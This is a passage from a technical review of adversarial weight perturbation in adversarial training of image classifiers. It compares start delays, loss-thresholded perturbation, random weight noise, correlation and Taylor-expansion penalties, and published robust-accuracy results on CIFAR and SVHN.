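Natural accuracy makes the delay an even less likely explanation. AWP usually lowers it, and Yu and colleagues found a drop from 86.5% to 85.7%. In the 2022 runs, natural accuracy was higher with AWP, at 87.8%, than with plain adversarial training, at 85.6%. But only the plain network was trained on standardised images, so part of both improvements may come from the preprocessing. The delay changes only the first 10 of 200 epochs, which seems unlikely to have such a large effect.

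Small differences in settings have misled researchers in this field before. Zhang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0002 for both TRADES and plain adversarial training, and found TRADES more robust. Rice and colleagues raised it to 0.0005 for plain adversarial training, which then matched TRADES. When later work used 0.0005 for both methods, TRADES was again more robust. A difference in robustness between two AWP set-ups is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the delay unless everything else is the same.

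### Late starts and early smoothing in related methods

Work on SAM gives indirect support for a late start. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied SAM only in the last few epochs of ordinary training. The networks generalised nearly as well as those trained with SAM throughout, and their minima were nearly as flat. They argue that SAM quickly leaves the minimum found by ordinary training and then settles in a flatter one in the same valley.

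If AWP works like SAM, skipping it for the first 10 or even 50 epochs should do no harm. The comparison is weaker when AWP starts after epoch 103, because test accuracy in ordinary training does not collapse late in the run and SAM does not have to recover it. After robust overfitting, a few epochs of AWP might flatten the loss landscape without recovering the lost robustness.

Evidence from another optimiser suggests that flattening the loss landscape from the start does no harm. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues applied Entropy-SGD to adversarial training. At each update, this method explores weights near the current ones, favouring those with low loss, and moves towards their average. On CIFAR-10 it learned faster per epoch than ordinary gradient descent and reached higher robust accuracy, in almost the same running time. On a Wide ResNet, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 51.9% to 53.3%. Adding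 Entropy-SGD to AWP raised it from 53.2% to 54.7%, and they suggest that the combination reduces underfitting.

Entropy-SGD's early benefits may not carry over to AWP, because Entropy-SGD averages over nearby weights whereas AWP looks for the worst ones. The result still shows that a network can learn robust features while its optimiser favours flat regions from the first epoch.

Schedules for the input budget offer limited guidance on scheduling γ, despite the similarity. Addepalli and colleagues combined a gradual rise in the input budget with other changes, so their results do not isolate its effect. The linear example also shows why an input budget may need a gradual start when a relative weight perturbation does not. AWP would not necessarily benefit from raising γ gradually just because this would be easy to program, or because methods that add random noise to the weights sometimes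 adjust the noise strength during training.

### Starting when the loss is low enough

Robust Weight Perturbation replaces the fixed start epoch with a test on each image's loss. Yu and colleagues compute the weight perturbation only from images whose adversarial loss is at or below a threshold c. They argue that most losses are above c early in training, so the method perturbs the weights little or not at all. As training progresses, more images qualify.

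For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. Run PGD on the images at the current weights, and set v to zero.
2. Compute the loss of each altered image at w + v, and select the images with a loss of at most c.
3. If there are none, stop the search. Otherwise add the gradient of their loss to v, and rescale v to length γ‖w‖.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken ten steps.
5. Take the training gradient at w + v using all the images, update the weights and subtract v.

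The update in step 3 is

$$v \leftarrow v + \nabla_v \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\ell(f_{w+v}(x_i'), y_i) \le c\right]\ell(f_{w+v}(x_i'), y_i), \qquad v \leftarrow \gamma\|w\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where the indicator is 1 for selected images and 0 for the rest. A threshold of zero gives plain adversarial training, and an infinite threshold gives AWP with ten weight steps. Each step can push some images above the threshold, and these no longer affect the next one.

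The threshold controls which images shape the perturbation but has almost no influence on its size. If only one image in the batch qualifies, v still has length γ‖w‖, and its direction depends on that image alone. The perturbation therefore starts at full size instead of growing as more images qualify. The first batches after it switches on also lack the property that motivated AWP, which is that many images share one perturbation.

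Yu and colleagues use a threshold of 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which have 10 classes each, and 4.0 for CIFAR-100. Converting these losses into probabilities shows how low the bar is:

| | 10 classes | 100 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the correct class when guessing evenly | 10% | 1% |
| Loss when guessing evenly | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Threshold | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Probability of the correct class at the threshold | 18.3% | 1.83% |

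In both cases an image qualifies once the network, under attack, gives the correct class about 1.8 times the probability expected by chance. A network that has learned anything will reach this level on some images. If 1% of images qualify, 72% of batches of 128 will contain at least one, and if 5% qualify, 99.9% will. The perturbation therefore probably switches on for nearly every batch very early in training, which makes the method a poor test of a long delay.

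### What the loss groups show about timing

The threshold comes from an experiment in which Yu and colleagues grouped the altered training images by loss and computed the weight perturbation from one group at a time. They trained PreAct ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20. Perturbations computed from low-loss images alone were enough to stop robust overfitting, but those computed from high-loss images did harm. They conclude that AWP works by keeping the network from memorising low-loss images.

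The experiment also gives evidence about when to perturb, although the paper does not discuss this. The loss ranges stay fixed while the network improves, so images move from the high-loss groups to the low-loss ones. At the start nearly every image has a high loss, and by the end of plain adversarial training the network classifies 84% of the training images correctly under attack. The choice of loss group therefore also affects when most of the perturbation happens, which is early for high-loss images and late for low-loss ones. The results fit the view that late perturbation helps and early perturbation has no effect or does some harm.

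They fit Yu and colleagues' explanation equally well, because the design changes the choice of images and the timing together. To separate the two, one could perturb the weights using all images but only after a set epoch, or select images by their rank within each batch so that the number selected stays constant.

### How much the threshold gains

On the running example, Yu and colleagues report a best PGD-20 accuracy of 58.6% for Robust Weight Perturbation, against 55.5% for AWP. At the last checkpoint, the accuracies are 58.0% and 54.6%. On CIFAR-100, the best result improves by only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs, even though its threshold is just as far above chance.

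For Wide ResNets they also used stronger attacks. The table shows how many points Robust Weight Perturbation gains over AWP.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | +1.2 | +4.3 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| TRADES | +1.6 | +1.3 | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| RST (500,000 extra images) | +0.9 | +0.4 | +1.5 | +0.6 |

With cross-entropy, more than three quarters of the PGD-20 gain disappears under AutoAttack. The gap in accuracy between the two attacks is 3.3 points for plain adversarial training, 4.9 for AWP and 8.3 for Robust Weight Perturbation. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 leaves accuracy at 62.9%, so a short attack does not explain the extra robustness against PGD, which seems to depend on the cross-entropy loss that PGD maximises.

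GAIRAT shows a much stronger version of this pattern. Kanai and colleagues measured 62.9% accuracy for a GAIRAT Wide ResNet under PGD, the same as for Robust Weight Perturbation, but only 41.8% under AutoAttack. They found that its cross-entropy gradients with respect to the pixels were unusually small, which weakens PGD. Robust Weight Perturbation may have a mild form of the same problem, since it discourages high confidence on easy images. Its AutoAttack accuracy of 54.6% is still a real improvement on AWP's 53.6%, because repeated runs varied by only about 0.1 points. The three-point gain on the running example could also shrink under AutoAttack, but no AutoAttack figure is available for it.

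Part of the remaining gain may also come from the longer weight search. The AWP baselines use their original settings, with one weight step, while Robust Weight Perturbation takes up to ten. In an ablation by Yu and colleagues, robust accuracy rose with the number of steps up to about seven, then levelled off. In a separate ablation with the other settings fixed, a wide range of thresholds beat both plain adversarial training and AWP, so selecting images does seem to help. However, Yu and colleagues chose the threshold by test accuracy, which makes the best value look slightly better than it is.

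The longer search also takes about 75% more computation per batch than default AWP, except during the probably short period when no image qualifies.

In the learning curves, robust accuracy under Robust Weight Perturbation keeps rising as training continues, and its clear lead over AWP appears in the later stages. This suggests that the gain comes from the choice of images late in training. A practitioner who wants only a later start can use a fixed delay, which adds no computation and needs no threshold.

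### A procedure for choosing the delay

A new set-up should by default have no delay, because this is simplest and matches the published AWP procedure. A reproduction of a published result should use the same delay, preprocessing and other script settings as the original. When training starts from pre-trained weights, the network already has useful features, so the argument for a delay, that early perturbation directions are uninformative, mostly no longer applies.

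1. Check that the logged ratio ‖v‖/‖w‖ is zero during the warm-up period and rises to γ at the first batch after it.

2. Log the training loss at w as well as at w + v. The loss at w + v jumps when the perturbation starts, and this jump can look like a failure. The loss at w shows whether learning has really suffered.

3. Use the run with γ = 0 from the tuning of γ to find the epoch at which robust accuracy on held-out images peaks. Start AWP well before that epoch. In the running example, the peak at 103 leaves plenty of room for a ten-epoch delay, but on SVHN the same delay would be too long.

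4. If the network fails to learn in the first few epochs, check whether the γ = 0 run has the same problem. If it does, AWP is not the cause. If it does not, try a delay of 5 or 10 epochs. If learning then stalls as soon as the perturbation starts, γ is probably too large.

5. With a learning-rate warm-up, keep AWP off until the learning rate reaches its full value. With an input-budget warm-up, a good first choice is to start AWP when the budget reaches its final value, so that v comes from attacks of the intended strength.

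6. To find out whether a delay helps, compare start epochs such as 0, 10, 50 and 100 and change nothing else. Runs with different delays are identical until the perturbation starts, so the γ = 0 run can supply the shared part. Save its weights, optimiser state and random-number state at epochs 10, 50 and 100, and continue from there with AWP. Together with a full run from epoch 0, this takes 640 new epochs instead of 800.

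7. Repeat the comparison with at least three seeds, and judge it by AutoAttack on held-out images. If single runs vary by 0.2 points, the difference between two averages of three has a standard error of about 0.16 points. A difference of half a point would then be fairly clear, but one of 0.2 would not.

8. Keep the delay at zero if the results are within the margin of error, unless the saving in computing time matters. Report the value either way, together with the epoch-numbering convention, so that others can repeat the run.

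## Adding random noise to the weights

AWP uses one forward-backward pass per batch to find a harmful direction for the weights. Random weight perturbation skips that pass and picks the direction by chance. For each layer l, the program draws Gaussian noise z and scales it to the allowed length:

$$v_l = \gamma\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{z_l}{\|z_l\|}$$

The rest of the training step is the same as in AWP. Using random noise avoids the extra forward-backward pass needed to compute an adversarial weight perturbation. This helps a lot in ordinary training, where SAM doubles the computation and noise adds almost none. In adversarial training with ten PGD steps, it only reduces the number of forward-backward passes per batch from 12 to 11. Noise would have to give nearly as much robustness as AWP to be worth using there, and plain noise does not.

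### Why random noise has to be larger

Near a minimum the gradient is almost zero, so the rise in loss depends on H, the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian):

$$L(w+v) - L(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^\top H v$$

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along its principal directions. A random move of length r in d dimensions spreads evenly over all of them, so its average squared length along each is r²/d. The worst move puts its whole length along the direction with the highest curvature, λ_max. The two rises are therefore

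$$\text{random: } \frac{r^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{2d}, \qquad \text{worst: } \frac{r^2\,\lambda_{\max}}{2}$$

where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures. To raise the loss as much as the worst move, random noise must be longer by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\lambda_{\max}}{\mathrm{tr}(H)}}$$

This factor is only 1.34 in the earlier model with two weights and curvatures of 1 and 9, but it becomes huge in a large network, where most directions are nearly flat. For example, if a network has 10 million weights, with a curvature of 100 in 1,000 directions and zero in the rest, the average curvature is 0.01.

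| Move | Length | Rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst direction | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Random direction | 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| Random direction | 10 | 0.5 |

The noise has to be 100 times as long. Drawing several random directions and keeping the worst would hardly help, because the rise in loss in this example varies by only about 4.5% between draws. The same averaging explains why the landscape plots along ten random directions looked so similar.

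The difference is even larger away from a minimum, because AWP also raises the loss by moving up its slope, whereas a random move is as likely to go downhill as uphill.

Noise also affects the weight update differently from AWP. The gradient of a quadratic loss is linear in the weights, so its average over many noise draws equals the gradient at the unperturbed weights. Noise therefore changes the average update only where the curvature varies, and there it shifts the update towards regions with lower average curvature. In the two-weight model, AWP shrinks the steep weight faster than plain training, while noise would only make the updates more erratic.

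### Plain noise in adversarial training

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* compares the two kinds of perturbation on the running example's network, with random perturbation sizes from 0.0001 to 2. On a network that had already finished plain adversarial training, random noise clearly raised the adversarial loss only at γ = 1, while AWP raised it much more at γ = 0.005.

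Training with noise gave a similar result. The landscape became flatter only at γ = 0.6 or more, and it took noise at γ = 1 to match the flatness that AWP reached at γ = 0.005, a factor of 200. By the formula above, this factor in a network with 11 million weights corresponds to about 275 directions sharing the highest curvature, with the rest flat. This estimate is rough because a quadratic approximation cannot be accurate when the noise has the same norm as the weights.

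A random vector is almost perpendicular to the weights, so noise with γ = 0.6 rotates a layer's weight vector by about 31 degrees, and noise with γ = 1 rotates it by 45 degrees. Robust test accuracy barely changed for γ up to 0.3. It fell at γ = 0.6 and above because robust accuracy on the training images collapsed. Noise strong enough to flatten the loss landscape also kept the network from learning the task well, so no noise size helped much.

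This is good evidence against simply replacing AWP's direction with a random one. It is weaker evidence against using noise in general, because later methods don't rely on the noisy gradient alone.

### What noise gains in ordinary training

Li, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, made random noise competitive with SAM, but for training on clean images rather than adversarial training. They call SAM "adversarial weight perturbation", so their results under that name are not about AWP as described here. On a trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, they found that noise needed a radius about 100 times larger than SAM's perturbation to raise the training loss by a similar amount.

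They also prove a bound on how well training with noise converges. It contains the term 2β²σ²d, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and β limits how fast the gradient can change. More training does not shrink this term, so strong noise may stop the network from settling into a minimum.

Their main remedy is to mix two gradients, one at noisy weights and one at the unmoved weights:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{2}\left[\nabla L_{B_1}(w+u) + \nabla L_{B_2}(w)\right]$$

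Here u is the noise, and B₁ and B₂ are different batches. Neither gradient depends on the other, so two devices can compute them at the same time. SAM cannot do this because the point where it computes the second gradient depends on the first. A smaller improvement, adaptive noise, adds less noise to filters whose past gradients were large.

The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images. The CIFAR networks are ResNet-18s and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50.

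| Method | Computation | Training time | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 1× | 1× | 96.1 | 78.1 | 76.6 |
| SAM | 2× | 2× | 96.6 | 80.5 | 77.2 |
| Noise | 1× | 1× | 96.0 | 80.2 | 76.8 |
| Adaptive noise | 1× | 1× | 96.3 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
| Mixed gradients | 2× | 1× in parallel | 96.6 | 81.2 | 77.8 |
| Mixed gradients, adaptive noise | 2× | 1× in parallel | 96.7 | 81.4 | 78.0 |

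Random noise alone gave most of SAM's gain on CIFAR-100 but none of it on CIFAR-10. The mixed methods did at least as well as SAM in all three columns. They also used twice as many images per update, but this explains little of their lead, because the adaptive version still reached 81.1% on CIFAR-100 when both gradients used the same batch.

When Li and colleagues computed SAM's weight perturbation on one batch and the training gradient on another, CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 80.5% to 78.3%, almost the level of ordinary training. The worst direction for one batch was close to random noise for the next. An AWP program should therefore use the same images for both steps. The result also suggests that the weaknesses a weight perturbation exploits may not be shared by many images outside the batch.

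Noise settings from different papers can be in different units. Li and colleagues' σ = 0.01 means that each weight receives noise of 1% of its whole filter's norm. A filter with 4,608 weights, as in the last layers of a ResNet-18, then receives noise of 0.01 × √4608, or 68% of its norm. This is equivalent to γ = 0.68, which is in the range that did damage in adversarial training. It is unclear whether Li and colleagues could use this much noise because clean training tolerates more of it or because they raised σ gradually.

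### Penalising correlated weights

*Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2022) uses random noise in its theory but does not add it to the weights during adversarial training. The paper derives a PAC-Bayes bound in which the noise on different weights of a layer can be correlated. The bound gets tighter as these correlations shrink, so the training method penalizes an estimate of the correlations.

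The estimate treats the covariance of the noise as the inverse of the Hessian. For a single layer, the Hessian splits approximately into a factor that depends on the layer's inputs and one that depends on the loss. The penalty uses only the inputs:

1. Run PGD as usual, and pass both the clean and the altered images through the network.
2. For each of the two sets, average the matrix aaᵀ over the batch, where a is the vector of inputs to the layer.
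3. Invert this matrix and rescale it so that every diagonal entry is 1. Call the result A.
4. Add α times the sum of the squared entries of both A matrices to the training loss.

If a layer has two inputs whose average squares are 1 and whose average product is 0.8, the off-diagonal entries of A are −0.8 and the squared entries of A sum to 3.28. If the average product were zero, the sum would be 2. In practice, the penalty therefore pushes the network towards features that do not duplicate each other.

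The matrix for the 512 inputs to a ResNet-18's last layer is not invertible when computed from a batch of 128 images, so a program has to stabilise it before inverting it, for example by adding a small constant to the diagonal.

In plain adversarial training on the running example, setting α = 0.1 raised natural accuracy from 82.4% to 83.7%, PGD-20 accuracy from 52.8% to 55.1% and AutoAttack accuracy from 47.1% to 48.3%. The gain under AutoAttack was about half the gain under PGD-20. At α = 0.3, PGD-20 accuracy was still 1.5 points above the baseline, but AutoAttack accuracy was 0.6 points below it. Tuning α with PGD alone could therefore select a network less robust than the one trained without the penalty.

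In *S2O*, the extended version, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) compute the penalty on the last layer only, but an epoch still takes 19% longer. Leaving the clean images out of the penalty roughly halves this overhead, but lowers natural accuracy by 0.8 points and accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.1 points. They also used the penalty to fine-tune a published network on a million generated images, and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 61.0% to 61.4%. The 61.0% is the published figure, so the five extra epochs could account for some of the gain.

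### Expanding the loss around the noise

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, bring actual noise into training. They start from TRADES and ask for the prediction to stay the same under attack on average over noisy weights w + u, where u has a standard deviation of 0.01. Averaging over many draws would be slow, so they expand the network's output in powers of u:

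$$f_{w+u}(x) \approx f_w(x) + \nabla_w f_w(x)^\top u + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top \nabla_w^2 f_w(x)\,u$$

For each batch, the method does the following:

1. Draw one u and keep it fixed.
2. Run ten PGD steps at the weights w + u, looking for images on which the prediction differs most from the prediction on the clean image.
3. Compare the outputs for the clean and altered images term by term: the outputs themselves, their first derivatives with respect to the weights, and their second derivatives.
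4. Add these differences to the clean cross-entropy, with weights of 6, 0.2 and 0.1, and update w.

If step 3 uses only the outputs, the method is almost exactly TRADES. Jin and colleagues combine the method with AWP by adding the noise to weights that AWP has already perturbed.

Jin and colleagues' derivation is loose. They justify splitting the loss into three terms with Jensen's inequality, which they state as the loss of a sum being at most the sum of the losses. But Jensen's inequality concerns averages, and the version for sums fails even for a simple convex loss such as (x − y)². If two differences are each 1, their losses add up to 2, but the loss of their sum is 4.

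Calculating all of a network's second derivatives also takes too much computation, so the training loss replaces them with sums of derivatives over groups of weights. The noise u no longer appears in those formulas and affects training only through the attack in step 2. The method is perhaps better understood as a penalty on how differently clean and attacked images depend on the weights.

The experiments are stronger than the theory. The table shows results for Wide ResNets trained with TRADES, with and without AWP. The 2022 and 2023 papers have separate baselines, and all values are percentages.

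| Data and method | Natural, no AWP | AutoAttack, no AWP | Natural, AWP | AutoAttack, AWP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2022 baseline | 84.0 | 52.7 | 85.0 | 56.2 |
| CIFAR-10, correlation penalty | 85.7 | 54.1 | 86.0 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 baseline | 84.7 | 53.0 | 85.2 | 56.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Taylor terms | 86.0 | 54.2 | 86.1 | 57.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 2022 baseline | 60.4 | 26.9 | 60.3 | 28.5 |
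| CIFAR-100, correlation penalty | 63.4 | 27.6 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 baseline | 60.2 | 26.9 | 60.4 | 28.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Taylor terms | 62.9 | 27.9 | 64.7 | 30.2 |

On its own, AWP improves AutoAttack accuracy more than either noise-based method does. On CIFAR-10, it adds more than three points, while each noise-based method adds less than one and a half. The noise-based methods improve natural accuracy more, especially on CIFAR-100, where they add about three points and AWP barely changes it. Combining AWP with a noise-based method keeps most of both benefits. The exception is the correlation penalty with AWP on CIFAR-10, which lost 0.3 points under AutoAttack while gaining 1.5 under PGD-20. On a ResNet-18, the same combination raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.7% to 52.4%.

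The gain from adding the Taylor terms to AWP also depends on the network and the budget. Under AutoAttack, it was 1.7 points for MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices, but only 0.2 for VGG-16, an older convolutional network. For a PreAct ResNet-18 with an L2 budget, it was 0.4 to 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the first-derivative term. With AWP, adding the second-derivative term raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. Differences this small are hard to trust, because AutoAttack accuracy did not vary smoothly with the strength of the terms. On a ResNet-18 without AWP, five increasing strengths gave 48.4%, 49.7%, 50.3%, 48.9% and 49.6%. The first-derivative term alone lengthened an epoch by 30% and raised memory use by 60%, while both terms together lengthened it by 42% and doubled memory use.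 AWP adds far less time and memory. The same group developed and tested both methods.

### Noise that stays on at test time

In all the work described so far, the finished network has fixed weights, and noise appears only in training or in the theory. Some networks still have noisy weights in use. Analogue chips, for example, store weights as electrical conductances, which are never exact. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* studies this case, but only on clean images.

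| Work | Attacked images | Where the noise appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* | Yes | Training |
| Jin and colleagues, correlation penalty | Yes | Theory only |
| Jin and colleagues, Taylor terms | Yes | Training |
| Li and colleagues | No | Training |
| *Incorruptible Neural Networks* | No | Training and testing |

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the better training method depended on how strong the noise was at test time. Each figure below is for that method's best setting. The ramped versions raise the perturbation from zero in proportion to the square of the elapsed training time.

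| Test noise | SAM (%) | Random noise (%) | SAM, ramped (%) | Random noise, ramped (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 79.1 | 77.7 | 79.5 | 78.3 |
| 0.03 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| 0.05 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 68.1 | 72.4 |
| 0.07 | 53.6 | 61.4 | 60.2 | 65.3 |

Networks trained with random weight noise performed best when the training noise was larger than the test noise. The best training noise was 0.06 for test noise of 0.05, and 0.05 for test noise of 0.03. Matching the two noise levels lowered the training loss but worsened generalisation.

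The same strategy did not work for SAM at constant strength. Large worst-case perturbations quickly moved the network into flat regions with tiny gradients, where training stalled before finding a good solution. Random noise caused the same problem, but less severely. The gradients were smallest in the early epochs, so it helped to start with small perturbations and gradually increase them. With this ramp, the best SAM radius rose from 0.3 to 1.0.

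These results are some evidence for raising AWP's γ gradually, but the evidence is weak at the perturbation sizes AWP uses. The ramp added nearly seven points to SAM under the strongest noise but only 0.4 under the weakest, which is about the spread between noise draws. Stalling early in training might still explain part of the low training accuracy at γ = 0.02 in the AWP experiments.

In simulations of two kinds of memory chip, SAM again did better when errors were small, and training with noise did better when they were large. On flash memory, which has small errors, SAM with a ramp reached 80.8%, against 79.0% for the best network trained with noise. On resistive memory, whose errors are about ten times as large, noise with a ramp reached 74.3% and the best SAM network reached 68.4%. The ramp did not always help, since SAM with a ramp reached only 66.2% on resistive memory.

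### Attacking a noisy network

A network trained with noise still has to be tested on attacked images. If the noise was present only in training, the tester should check that it is off and then run AutoAttack as usual. If the noise stays on during testing, the right test depends on how often it changes.

Programming a chip introduces some weight errors that then stay constant. Each chip is therefore an ordinary network with slightly wrong weights, and an attacker who has the chip can attack those exact weights. A fair test simulates several chips, runs AutoAttack separately against each one and averages the results. Attacking the noise-free network and testing the resulting images on the chips measures only what an attacker without access to the chips could do.

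Other noise changes every time the network runs. Ordinary PGD then follows a different gradient at each step, much of it noise, and can fail even when adversarial examples are easy to find. The remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to average the gradient over K draws at every step:

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{x}\,\ell(f_{w+u_k}(x'), y)$$

Suppose the true average gradient for a pixel is 0.1 and individual draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single draw has the right sign 58% of the time, the average of 20 draws 81% of the time, and the average of 100 draws 98% of the time. AutoAttack has a setting for randomized networks that averages over 20 draws. This takes a lot of computation, since 20 attack steps with 20 draws each require 400 forward-backward pairs. The tester should increase the number of draws, K, and the number of steps until robust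 accuracy stops falling.

Counting an image as broken after a single error can also make the network look weaker than it is. If the network misclassifies an image in 10% of noise draws without any attack, four attempts will produce at least one error 34% of the time. A better procedure uses one set of draws to choose the most damaging attack for each image and a fresh set to measure how often that attack succeeds. If the deployed system averages its predictions over several draws, the attack and the scoring should do the same.

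### Choosing between AWP and noise

AWP should be the first choice for a network with fixed weights that must withstand attacked images. It takes less compute than either noise-based method and improves AutoAttack accuracy more. Plain Gaussian noise is not a useful substitute here, and it saves only one pass in twelve, which is too little to matter.

Adding a noise-based method to AWP makes sense when natural accuracy also matters and there is enough time and memory. The Taylor method with only the first-derivative term is more promising because it improved both natural and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The correlation penalty takes less computation but is less reliable under AutoAttack. It is simplest to tune γ for AWP first, hold it fixed, and then compare runs with and without the added terms using AutoAttack on held-out images. It also helps to log ‖u‖/‖w‖ for each layer,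 because noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on every weight has length 15.5 in a layer of 2.4 million weights, which could be longer than the layer's weight vector.

The case for adding noise is stronger in ordinary training. The noise adds almost no computation, and with two devices the mixed-gradient version takes about as long to train as ordinary gradient descent and matches or beats SAM.

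If the hardware will disturb the weights, training should include noise somewhat stronger than the expected errors, increased gradually. SAM is the better choice when those errors are small. If the noisy chip must also classify adversarial images, the natural candidate is AWP with random noise added to the adversarially perturbed weights, but none of these studies tested that combination with noise still applied at test time.

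## Measured gains in robust accuracy

AWP can stop robust accuracy from falling late in training, and it can also raise the peak that robust accuracy reaches. Anyone who saves the best checkpoint already avoids the late fall, so they gain only from a higher peak. The evidence for both effects is strong when the network trains on a standard dataset alone, but much weaker for today's leading training recipes, which add millions of synthetic images.

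### One network, three datasets, two budgets

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* measured both effects on the running example, using PGD-20 over five runs. AWP raised robust accuracy at the final epoch by 10.29 points. A higher peak accounted for 2.60 of those points, and a smaller drop after the peak, 0.66 points instead of 8.35, accounted for the other 7.69. The standard deviation across runs was at most 0.4 points, which gives the gain at the peak a standard error of about 0.2, so chance is not a plausible explanation for that gain.

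The same comparison on SVHN and CIFAR-100, and with an L2 budget of 128/255, gave these results (all in %, with the natural accuracy change in points):

| Dataset and budget | Best, plain | Best, AWP | Last, plain | Last, AWP | Natural accuracy change at best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN, L-infinity | 53.4 | 59.1 | 44.5 | 55.9 | +1.7 |
| SVHN, L2 | 66.9 | 72.6 | 65.0 | 67.7 | +2.3 |
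| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 52.8 | 55.4 | 44.4 | 54.7 | −3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 69.2 | 72.7 | 65.9 | 72.1 | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 27.2 | 30.7 | 20.8 | 30.3 | −2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 41.3 | 45.6 | 35.3 | 44.7 | +2.4 |

In all six settings, the final AWP network was 0.9 to 3.3 points more robust than the best plain network. This is the clearest evidence that AWP raises peak robustness, because the comparison favours plain training. The plain network is the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy in the whole run, while the AWP network is the one at epoch 200.

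With AWP, robust accuracy fell less between its peak and the end of training in five of the six settings. The exception was SVHN under L2, where the drop grew from 1.8 points to 4.8. The AWP network still finished ahead there, but only because its peak was 5.7 points higher. It is therefore still worth saving the best checkpoint when training with AWP.

The paper's sweep of γ used CIFAR-10 test images, which could inflate the CIFAR-10 result. The other datasets are a fairer check, and their gains at the peak were larger, at 3.5 to 5.8 points.

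Other groups found similar results. In the running example, Yu and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell only slightly late in training with AWP. Stutz and colleagues, who did not use early stopping, found a large gain from AWP at the end of training.

### The cost in natural accuracy

At the best checkpoint of the running example, the model trained with AWP makes 357 more mistakes on the 10,000 unaltered test images than the model trained without it, but 260 fewer under attack. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, AWP is better only when attackers have altered more than about 58% of the inputs. At the last checkpoint the threshold is about 25%, because the model trained without AWP has lost so much robustness by then.

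Natural accuracy rose in four of the six settings, and on CIFAR-100 under L-infinity the loss shrank from 2.1 points at the best checkpoint to 0.2 at the last. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* suggests that photographs are harder than coloured digits and that the L2 budget is easier than the L-infinity one. An L-infinity attack at 8/255 can change a CIFAR image by a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, while the L2 budget allows only 0.50, and a weaker attack leaves less conflict between natural and robust accuracy.

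Raising β in TRADES can increase robust accuracy while lowering natural accuracy, so a gain in robust accuracy alone does not prove that a method is better. The most convincing settings are those where both accuracies rise.

### Wide ResNets under AutoAttack

The best-known AWP figures come from Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with γ = 0.005. They date from 2020, when AWP networks ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard both with and without extra data. In the table, only pre-training and RST use extra images. Gains are in percentage points, and all other values are in %.

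| Training method | Natural, without AWP | Natural, with AWP | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP | AutoAttack gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 86.07 | 85.57 | 52.60 | 54.04 | +1.44 |
| TRADES | 84.65 | 85.36 | 53.08 | 56.17 | +3.09 |
| MART | 84.17 | 84.43 | 51.10 | 54.23 | +3.13 |
| Pre-training | 87.89 | 88.33 | 54.92 | 57.39 | +2.47 |
| RST | 89.69 | 88.25 | 59.53 | 60.05 | +0.52 |

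With cross-entropy, AWP lowered natural accuracy by only 0.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the smaller network in the running example. This fits the idea that a larger network has spare capacity to withstand weight changes, although γ may also have differed. With TRADES, MART and pre-training, both natural and robust accuracy rose. AWP also improved accuracy against the SPSA attack in all five rows, by 1.1 to 3.9 points. SPSA estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone, so masked gradients are unlikely to explain the gains.

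However, some of the baselines are not matched runs. The paper compares its AutoAttack results with those on a leaderboard, and its baseline figures for TRADES, pre-training and RST are identical to those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks published networks by robust accuracy. For TRADES and pre-training, the leaderboard's natural accuracies differ from those in the paper's table, so the table's natural and AutoAttack figures without AWP probably come from different networks. The TRADES network on the leaderboard also used a budget of 0.031, slightly under 8/255, and a weaker weight decay than the AWP runs. Such differences could account for part of the 3.09 points.

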